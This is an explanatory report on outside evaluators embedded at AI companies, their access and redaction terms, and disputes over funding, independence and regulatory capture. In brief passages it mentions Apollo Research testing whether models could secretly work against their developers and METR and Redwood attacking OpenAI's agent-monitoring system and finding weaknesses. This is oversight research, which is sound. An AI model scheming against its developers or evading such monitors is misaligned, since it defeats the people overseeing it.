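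Anthropic said it can't publish everything about the safety of its models, because some of it is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious people. The evaluators are meant to review this material on the public's behalf and report their conclusions. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

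Companies had a kind of veto over some of METR's earlier work. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies, which then had approval over their own non-public evidence, according to METR's announcement as reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The October terms gave METR a firmer right to publish, since a company with only a redaction right can remove information from a report but cannot stop it. The value of those terms still depends on how much Anthropic chooses to redact.

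### Accenture at Anthropic, and four assessors at OpenAI

Anthropic made a different arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. The work includes red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and testing the model's safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

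METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, while Accenture does this work as a business. Accenture also earns money by helping companies and governments adopt AI, so it has a reason to want customers to trust the technology. But it has tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue and could withstand a dispute with Anthropic. Its consultants probably also have fewer friends there than METR's staff do. If METR and Accenture reached the same conclusion about a model, their agreement would be stronger evidence than agreement between METR and another small nonprofit with the same donors and social circle.

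Anthropic admitted that there were not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, or any settled way to pay for their work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged in September to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Each group gets the resources its project needs, such as source code, training data or saved versions of a model from different stages of training. An employee is more likely than a visitor with a defined project to come across a problem that nobody asked about.

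| Evaluator and company | Work | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assessing risks from Anthropic's models | Six staff with access like an employee's; no company veto; narrow redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards | Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
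| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Examining a model's inner workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo accepted an unusual condition that bars it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having one employee's mistaken remark reported as fact. It also keeps Apollo from publishing embarrassing information from an employee without the company's agreement or independent proof.

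Goodfire's role is the least like an outside check. Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work, and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire had refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that OpenAI reportedly considered buying is still an odd choice of independent assessor.

### What METR concluded in November

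On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published the result of its largest investigation at the company so far. It wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from AI helping with the research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI inside the company.

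Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR saw test results for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves, so it relied on Anthropic's own measurements.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times the earlier rate or as high as 3 times.

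Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

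The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores would be misleading.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain why Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. Taken at face value, this means that without AI's help, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

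In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason, since the programmers in its 2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considered the central finding significant despite these qualifications, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year. The range is wide enough to fit very different expectations. A factor of 1.3 is a modest improvement that a good year of hiring might produce, while a factor of 3 would mean the company makes three years of its earlier progress in one year.

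### The evidence that Anthropic removed

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to tell readers when Anthropic did so and whether a finding depended on the missing material. The report opens by stating that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

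Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential information that could help other AI developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, agreed with many of METR's findings in a post on X. He granted that the missing details would make the assessment harder for outsiders to verify, but said they were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up. According to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and warned that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

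The reason is plausible, since a company that had just called for slower progress would not want to publish instructions for going faster. But a company about to sell shares would also want to keep such details from its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which motive mattered more.

The redactions prevent anyone else from examining the same evidence and reaching a different conclusion. This matters because METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Another expert with the same documents might have estimated 1.4 or 3. The redactions don't make METR's own estimate biased, because its team saw the evidence before making up its mind.

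METR's redactions mattered less in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 than in the Anthropic assessment, where its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Sato, writing for METR on the forum LessWrong, listed what METR had removed from the GPT-5 evaluation, including details of a checklist of assurances and some long extracts from the model's reasoning. None of this material had affected METR's conclusions.

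The removal of most of the best evidence is hard to reconcile with the "narrow" redactions announced on 15 October. METR had begun its assessment two months before that announcement and may have been working under older terms, which might explain the discrepancy. If Anthropic removes as much from the next assessment, the October promise will look rather empty.

### An evaluator discussing a job with Anthropic

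METR also disclosed that one person working on its review of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in the relevant report.

Discussing a job with a company while evaluating it is a more direct conflict of interest than most of the ties in this field. Someone waiting for an offer has a personal reason not to annoy the people who will make it, and that reason is strongest in the weeks when they are judging the company's evidence. It is less clear which way this would bias the estimate. The applicant might play down an awkward finding or adopt the opinions of future colleagues, many of whom think AI is advancing very fast.

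Taking the person off the work would have been safer, but with so few people on the job, METR would have lost a large share of the available labor. Finding a replacement with the right skills and no ties to Anthropic might have taken weeks. Such problems make recusal difficult in a small field, so METR and similar groups rely heavily on disclosure.

Disclosure helps less when the evidence is secret. Readers of METR's assessment know that one team member had an interest, but they can't check the documents the team judged, so they can only trust the whole report a little less.

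### Gyges's case against METR

On 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei's essay, Gyges published the most detailed criticism of embedding METR at Anthropic. Gyges praised METR's professionalism and candor but concluded that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic.

Much of the argument concerns METR's independence. METR's staff have friends at the AI companies, METR accepts free tokens, and the main donors in the field hold Anthropic shares. Gyges adds that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a program that Coefficient Giving funded at RAND, a research organization. Gyges suspects everyone understood that the money would end up at METR but admits to having no proof. Even if that is right, $10 million is small next to the $71 million that donors committed to METR in half a year.

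The other objections would apply even if METR had no such ties. Anthropic has thousands of employees, while METR has about 35, few of whom work directly on evaluating models. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges points out that a bank's supervisors work for the government and can have people prosecuted, and calls Amodei's comparison a "malicious lie" meant to sabotage real regulation. Gyges argues that METR became complicit by not correcting it, and would have preferred a legal agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

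METR has not claimed the powers of a bank examiner. It described its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and said that nobody should call them audits. Anthropic has also claimed less than its chief executive's analogy suggests, saying that embedded evaluators make its accountability "more verifiable" and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. With these statements, METR and Anthropic answer the charge that METR is pretending to be a regulator, but they also concede Gyges's point about power, since METR can tell the public about a danger but can't make Anthropic do anything about it.

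The point about staffing is partly right. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's time. That was enough to investigate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but not to monitor a company of Anthropic's size. Financial auditors can manage by checking only a sample of transactions, but they choose the sample themselves, while Anthropic could decline METR's requests.

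Gyges's strongest argument is that METR's access can be withdrawn. An evaluator that expects to come back next year has a reason to be tactful in this year's report, even if the company has done nothing improper. Gyges's article appeared before METR's November assessment, so readers can compare its prediction with what METR did when it disagreed with Anthropic.

### Two disagreements with Anthropic

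The first disagreement came in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February Risk Report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had become too good for most of its tests of independent work.

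METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. The survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

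METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. Anthropic planned to revise its report in response. METR published one review of the version it first received and another that anticipated the changes. It recommended that people read the first, whereas an evaluator trying to please Anthropic would have recommended the second.

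The second disagreement concerned Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, in which the company told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic also said it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models (Benzinga, 2026).

METR read a private version of the same report, and Brinsa describes how it differed from the public one. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

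In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

These reviews are good evidence that METR doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic gives it. They also weaken the argument about access, since Anthropic responded to the critical May review by giving METR more access in August and October. But both times METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, probably the conclusion Anthropic cared about most. A company may not mind an evaluator criticizing its surveys if the evaluator endorses its overall verdict. Nobody knows how Anthropic would react if METR, shortly before a launch, called the model too dangerous to release, because that hasn't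 happened yet.

How much credit METR deserves also depends on the bias a reader suspects. A reader who suspects METR of going easy on Anthropic should treat both disagreements as findings against interest. They are not findings against interest if the suspicion is that METR exaggerates danger to please worried donors, because METR thought each time that Anthropic was too relaxed. In that case, the finding against interest is that METR called the risk of catastrophe low.

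The timing of the November assessment also makes it unclear which result would have served Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that Anthropic had invited METR in as the company prepared to sell shares. The finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before would please some investors, but it embarrassed a chief executive who had just asked everyone to slow down, and it could encourage regulators to step in.

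### Why access makes METR both more and less believable

The August report shows that access gave METR information an outside critic with no ties to the company would have missed. Anthropic had said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but METR had read the private version and could say that the company was less certain than it sounded. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which can be long before the public hears of the model.

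Access to Anthropic gives METR more to report and makes its reports better informed, but METR depends on Anthropic's permission, the company's choice of which requests to grant and its redactions. METR's staff also work beside people whom some of them already know socially. A reader who doubts the reports therefore has fewer ways to check them.

The calculation from earlier gives a rough idea of how these effects compare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unbiased outsider using only public data reports "fast" 60% of the time when progress is fast and 30% of the time when it is slow. The outsider's "fast" report has a likelihood ratio of 2. An evaluator with inside access makes fewer mistakes, so it gets "fast" 80% of the time when progress is fast and 10% of the time when it is slow, but with probability b it reports "fast" whatever it sees. The two reports are equally strong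 evidence when

(b + 0.8(1 − b)) / (b + 0.1(1 − b)) = 2, which gives b = 0.375.

With these numbers, the inside evaluator remains the better source unless it would ignore its evidence more than a third of the time. That is more bias than METR's record suggests. The advantage shrinks if public data are better than the example assumes, or if the company shows the evaluator a misleading selection of its records, which could lead even a completely honest evaluator to the wrong conclusion.

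Independent repetition of METR's work would help credibility more than any disclosure. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A second evaluator with different donors could read the redacted evidence and report whether it reached the same estimate. Readers could then compare the two judgments without Anthropic having to reveal its secrets. Candidates include Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, which already work with Anthropic, and Hugging Face, which was in early talks with it.

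### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged employees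 from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be largely true. A researcher whose job includes briefing an outside evaluator could still share something that company policy protects, and the company could enforce that policy more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed.

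OpenAI kept working with METR. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. The November agreement gave METR more work at the company. But according to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the November agreements unacceptable.

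The dismissals could still affect what METR and Apollo learn at OpenAI. An employee who remembers the October dismissals may answer an evaluator's questions cautiously, or check with a manager first. METR's interviews at Anthropic produced some of its most useful details, including one researcher's account of trying far more ideas now that AI does the coding. If employees at either company withhold such details, the evaluators may not notice, and their reports will look just as thorough.

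## How journalists and lawmakers use information about funding and ties

Most people who heard about METR's November assessment of Anthropic learned of it from a news story, in which a reporter had only a few words to explain what METR was. Lawmakers get similarly short descriptions of research groups from staff, lobbyists and reporters. Information about who funds these groups has been public for years and has led to several political fights.

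### How news stories described METR

Chan and Huamani, who covered the assessment for the Associated Press, called METR "an independent monitoring group" in their first sentence. Later in the article, they explained that METR runs on donations, takes no payment for its work, and has received access and tokens from the companies it works with. They also reported that Anthropic's redactions had limited the detail METR could give.

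Other outlets ran the same story under their own headlines. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* both omit the word "independent" from the headline. KSL, a Utah broadcaster, did call METR "an independent group" in its summary, but its photo caption described the research group as "claiming" the result. The Scripps television stations kept "independent monitoring group" in their summary but used "reportedly" in the headline, Associated Press' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

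This sample is small, and one pair of reporters wrote all four versions, so they don't show how four newsrooms separately judged METR's independence. Two accounts by other writers were more neutral. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) called METR "an AI research nonprofit", and Lorica wrote only of "a small team from METR".

The accounts also differed on the redactions. Lorica told readers that Anthropic had removed much of the evidence METR found most informative, which is close to METR's own statement that a majority of it was removed. The Associated Press reported that some detail was missing, but not that it included most of the best evidence.

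Chan and Huamani's sentence about access and tokens closely follows one on METR's home page. They probably reported the tie because it was easy for a reporter on deadline to find. They did not mention that one person on the review had been discussing a job with Anthropic, which METR had also disclosed, or that some of the field's largest donors hold Anthropic shares.

Calling METR "independent" is fair in that Anthropic neither employs nor pays it, but the word can hide how much METR needs Anthropic's cooperation. Chan and Huamani gave readers some of the facts needed to see this, but anyone who read only a summary saw just the word "independent".

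### Who pays for reporting on AI

The people who fund evaluators also fund some of the journalists who write about them. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for fellowships that place reporters in newsrooms to cover AI, and publishes Transformer, the outlet that reported on Anthropic's donors. In October 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) described the Center as "close to the AI safety movement" and reported that it would spend the $10 million by the end of 2027. The money can go to newsrooms, media ventures and series about AI, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026).

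Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that the first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the US public broadcaster NPR. NPR will also receive a separate $250,000. The podcast's hosts, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, previously made *Hard Fork* for the *New York Times*. Newton has told listeners that his partner works at Anthropic.

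Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in donations to the Center since 2022. Coefficient Giving, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic, supplied 89%, and Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic, supplied 8%. The smaller donors include Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research and gave $10,000. That amount is trivial, but the Center pays journalists to cover his field.

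Critics of the Center object that people who believe AI is dangerous are paying for the reporting that informs the public about whether it is. A donor could influence coverage without interfering with any article. Tobacco companies steered attention by choosing which scientists to fund. A donor to journalism can similarly pay for reporters to cover AI catastrophe and leave other subjects, such as AI's use in medicine, to newsrooms' shrinking budgets.

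The Center says that host newsrooms control what fellows write and that donors have no say in coverage. Newsrooms that host its fellows say the same, and some disclose the arrangement. NBC News, for example, noted the Center's support in a fellow's biography. This addresses the concern that donors could interfere with articles, but not the concern that their funding could affect which subjects get reporters.

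Transformer's record is some evidence of editorial independence. It published Witkin's attack on METR's graph and a detailed explanation of how Anthropic's rising value could affect the budgets of safety groups, including those that fund Transformer. Both pieces went against the interests a critic would expect Transformer to serve. They are weaker evidence about the Center's fellows elsewhere, who answer to different editors, and readers can't tell from them which stories nobody commissioned.

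Mowshowitz, who shares many of the donors' concerns, reviewed the Center for people considering donating to it. He thought it had supported at least one person who went on to do good work, but was not sure the field needed more investment, since he never ran short of technology reporting to read.

AI companies fund journalism too. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism, with $25 million in cash to US newsrooms over the last few years. That is almost exactly what the Tarbell Center has received from all its donors. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, disclosed that he occasionally consults for two of the organizations that distribute OpenAI's grants.

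Tofel generally opposes vetting donors to journalism. He argues that a newsroom with a list of banned donors would raise doubts about whether it could cover those donors fairly, and might seem to endorse any donor not on the list. He would have accepted money from the Koch family, whose politics many journalists dislike, but he thought OpenAI's giving called for some caution.

Much of OpenAI's funding has gone to newsroom experiments with AI, while the Center pays people to report on AI. The Center therefore has a more direct way to influence coverage. But OpenAI is a subject of that coverage, and a local paper that depends on its grants has a reason to hesitate before investigating it. Licensing deals create a similar tie on a larger scale. In 2023, the Associated Press and Axel Springer, which owns Politico, agreed to license their journalism to OpenAI.

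### Advisers in Congress and a think tank at the White House

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, was paying the salaries of AI advisers throughout Washington. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that placed fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Bordelon that the network was drawing lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also suspected that the licensing rules some safety advocates favored would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, to which Open Philanthropy's leaders had personal ties.

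Horizon says that it takes no side on policy and that host offices direct its fellows' work. Congress has relied for decades on fellows paid by outside organizations because its own offices have few technical specialists. In December 2023 Bordelon reported that companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society. The society defended its program in terms similar to Horizon's. A reader who objects to Horizon's fellows because of their funder should object at least as much to these fellows, whose funders would be subject to the laws under discussion.

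Horizon continued to place fellows after both stories appeared. Congress did not pass the licensing rules that critics feared, but it passed no broad AI law in those years, so the reporting is unlikely to be the reason.

Bordelon's other December story was about RAND. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, and RAND staff had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required companies to report to the government on the training and safety testing of the most powerful models. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

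RAND replied that its advice was independent and nonpartisan. The order was already in force when the story appeared and remained so until President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Trump had campaigned against the order as a burden on innovation, an objection that did not depend on who had advised on it. The clearest change was that Matheny left the trust in December 2023, which Anthropic said he did to preempt possible conflicts with RAND's policy work.

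That month, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties raised a different objection in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up the US AI Safety Institute. They had heard that NIST planned to fund AI safety research by outside groups without an open competition. They wrote that researchers in the field often cited one another and had not revised their work in response to outside experts' criticism. This complaint was about how the field checked its work, so it would have applied regardless of who the donors were.

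### A safety advocate's stake in a startup

The next dispute was about a direct financial interest. In 2024 California's legislature was considering SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors every year. One of the bill's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a startup that sold tools for testing and securing AI models.

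In July 2024 the technology publication Pirate Wires drew attention to the overlap between Hendrycks's support for the bill and his stake in Gray Swan. Opponents of the bill accused him of promoting a law that would create customers for his own company. The accusation was partly speculative, since nobody could know whether developers would hire Gray Swan for their audits. But a law that requires testing is good for a company that sells testing tools, and a reasonable outsider would have wanted to know about the stake.

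Hendrycks gave up his equity and challenged the investors fighting the bill to do the same. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm and one of the bill's loudest opponents, kept its AI investments. Removing the interest that critics had complained about did not turn them into supporters of the bill, which suggests that his stake had given them an additional argument but was not the reason for their opposition.

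The legislature passed the bill anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled out models for their size and cost and ignored whether people used them in risky settings. He did not mention Gray Swan. Newsom had also heard objections from OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, a San Jose Democrat who had signed the letter to NIST. She complained that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers.

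Newsom then asked a group of experts, co-led by Fei-Fei Li and two others, to advise him on AI. Li had argued publicly against SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz was an investor in her company, World Labs. It is hard to defend treating Hendrycks's stake as disqualifying but Li's as unimportant. But the group's June 2025 report recommended more transparency from AI companies, whistleblower protections and third-party evaluation, which is not what her investors' interests would predict. California based a narrower safety law, SB 53, partly on that report.

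### Objections to Paul Christiano's appointment

In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that some unnamed NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the AI Safety Institute. They feared that his connection to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Christiano had led a research team at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and was a trustee of Anthropic's trust. He had publicly put the chance of a disastrous outcome from AI at around even odds.

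The argument for appointing Christiano was that very few people had experience testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and he had founded one of the first groups to do it. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, named him the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024 and said the institute needed the country's best talent. Christiano left Anthropic's trust to take the job. No one publicly resigned in protest.

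The staff objected to his formal tie to Anthropic, but mainly to his beliefs. Leaving the trust removed the tie but could not change what he believed. If a government excluded everyone with strong views about AI risk, it would exclude most of the people who have studied the subject, including those who are sure that the risk is small.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to check. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal result of regulation, because companies care far more about a rule than the public does and work harder to shape it. Critics accuse leading AI companies of exaggerating danger to obtain rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

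In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. He repeated the accusation in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its model to attack companies and governments. When Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for urgent regulation, LeCun told him he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture and were using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. Meta had released many of its own models openly, so LeCun's employer also had an interest in how open models were regulated.

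David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known version of the charge in October 2025. After Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears about the technology, Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting startups.

Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic preferred a national standard and had supported SB 53 only because Congress had not produced one. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no business sense.

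Sacks claims both that Anthropic would gain from the rules it proposes and that its warnings are false. People can judge the first claim by reading the rules. An exemption for small companies makes it less likely that Anthropic would gain, though a law could still hurt a rival of its own size. Even if Anthropic would gain, its warnings could be true, since a company can profit from a rule against a real danger, as a seat belt manufacturer would from a law requiring seat belts.

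SB 1047 only partly fits the capture theory. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system in 2023, but OpenAI opposed the California bill a year later. Anthropic asked the legislature to weaken the bill and then said, without quite endorsing it, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. If these companies wanted a safety law to hold back competitors, they passed up a good chance to get one. A defender of the theory could answer that they wanted a gentler federal law, which they could influence more easily.

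In November 2025, the *New York Times* reported that Sacks, a venture capitalist, had kept hundreds of investments in technology companies, many of them connected to AI, while shaping the government's AI policy. Sacks rejected the article and said he had followed the ethics rules, which had required him to sell some holdings.

### Audits in California and money in elections

The capture charge takes a different form when lawmakers consider requiring outside evaluation. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits by evaluators, and lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall, similar to the accusation against Hendrycks, is that mandatory audits would guarantee work for a small group of organizations, some of which advise governments on what audits should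 involve.

How much an evaluator would gain from mandatory audits depends on how it earns money. Apollo Research charges for its work, so a mandate would bring it customers. METR takes no fees from the companies it examines, but a mandate could still bring it more influence, access and donations. Legislators should therefore expect evaluators to recommend audits whether or not audits work. The useful evidence would be details that an evaluator has no reason to volunteer, such as which requests for information a company has refused.

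The industry's political spending is much larger than the interests at stake in any of these disputes. Leading the Future, a group of political funds, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway. The group says it wants one national set of AI rules instead of differing state laws. Meta set up separate funds for state elections.

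Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress who had co-written a state bill on AI safety. Early ads from an affiliated fund attacked his past job at the data company Palantir and the company's work for immigration enforcement, although Lonsdale had co-founded Palantir. Viewers would have had little reason to suspect that the AI industry had paid for the ads. Bores publicized the attack and used it to raise money.

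These backers openly sought a political result, unlike a think tank or an evaluator, whose influence depends on people accepting its findings as impartial. Federal filings name the backers' donors, so reporters could identify the interest quickly, but voters who see only the advertisement don't learn who the donors are. The sums are also far larger than anything METR or Epoch spends on publicity.

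Anthropic has also spent money on elections, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Safety advocates who discount Andreessen Horowitz's arguments because of its portfolio have to accept the same reasoning about this donation. The donation gives Sacks's side a better example of interested advocacy than a Coefficient grant to a research group does, because Anthropic itself supplied the money and chose to spend it on politics.

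### Whether ties changed anyone's mind

In these disputes, people who pointed out someone's ties usually already disagreed with that person. Opponents of SB 1047 publicized Hendrycks's equity, and supporters of AI regulation publicized Sacks's investments. Both sides had genuine conflicts of interest, but neither treated its own as a reason to change its position.

The pattern is strong for public figures, but the evidence about everyone else is weaker. A tie becomes a public dispute only when somebody objects loudly, so the record leaves out legislative aides who learn about a report's funding and quietly put it aside, as well as those who find the report persuasive anyway. Lofgren may be the closest example of someone whom the arguments could have moved. She supported NIST's work on AI and still questioned the quality of safety research, but her stated reasons concerned its methods and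 priorities.

Information about ties had a clearer effect on the people who held them. Matheny and Christiano left Anthropic's trust, and Hendrycks gave up his shares. Each could remove a formal tie without changing his views or his advice. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to see its models cannot remove that tie without giving up the work.

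## What disclosure and independence rules catch and miss

Evaluators can't drop every tie, so they write rules about which ties to refuse, which to accept and disclose, and when someone with a tie has to step aside. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce each publish such rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation groups, has published a shared standard, AEF-1.

### Four sets of rules

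| Rules | Money | Staff with ties |
|---|---|---|
| METR | No money from AI companies and no donations from frontier company employees; accepts free tokens | Asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would trust the assessment less; reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest |
| Apollo Research | Charges market rates; no fee that depends on the result; no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates | Recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the organization |
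| Transluce | Accepts donations from company employees and publishes their share of revenue; discloses any paid evaluation | Staff report possible conflicts; recuses anyone who works for the company or has a significant financial interest in it |
| AEF-1 | The company under evaluation may not control the evaluator financially | Evaluators disclose relevant conflicts and fill in a checklist, which includes whether staff currently work for the company or a direct competitor |

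METR has the strictest rules on money. It says independent funding lets it pursue the research it finds most promising and helps keep that research accurate.

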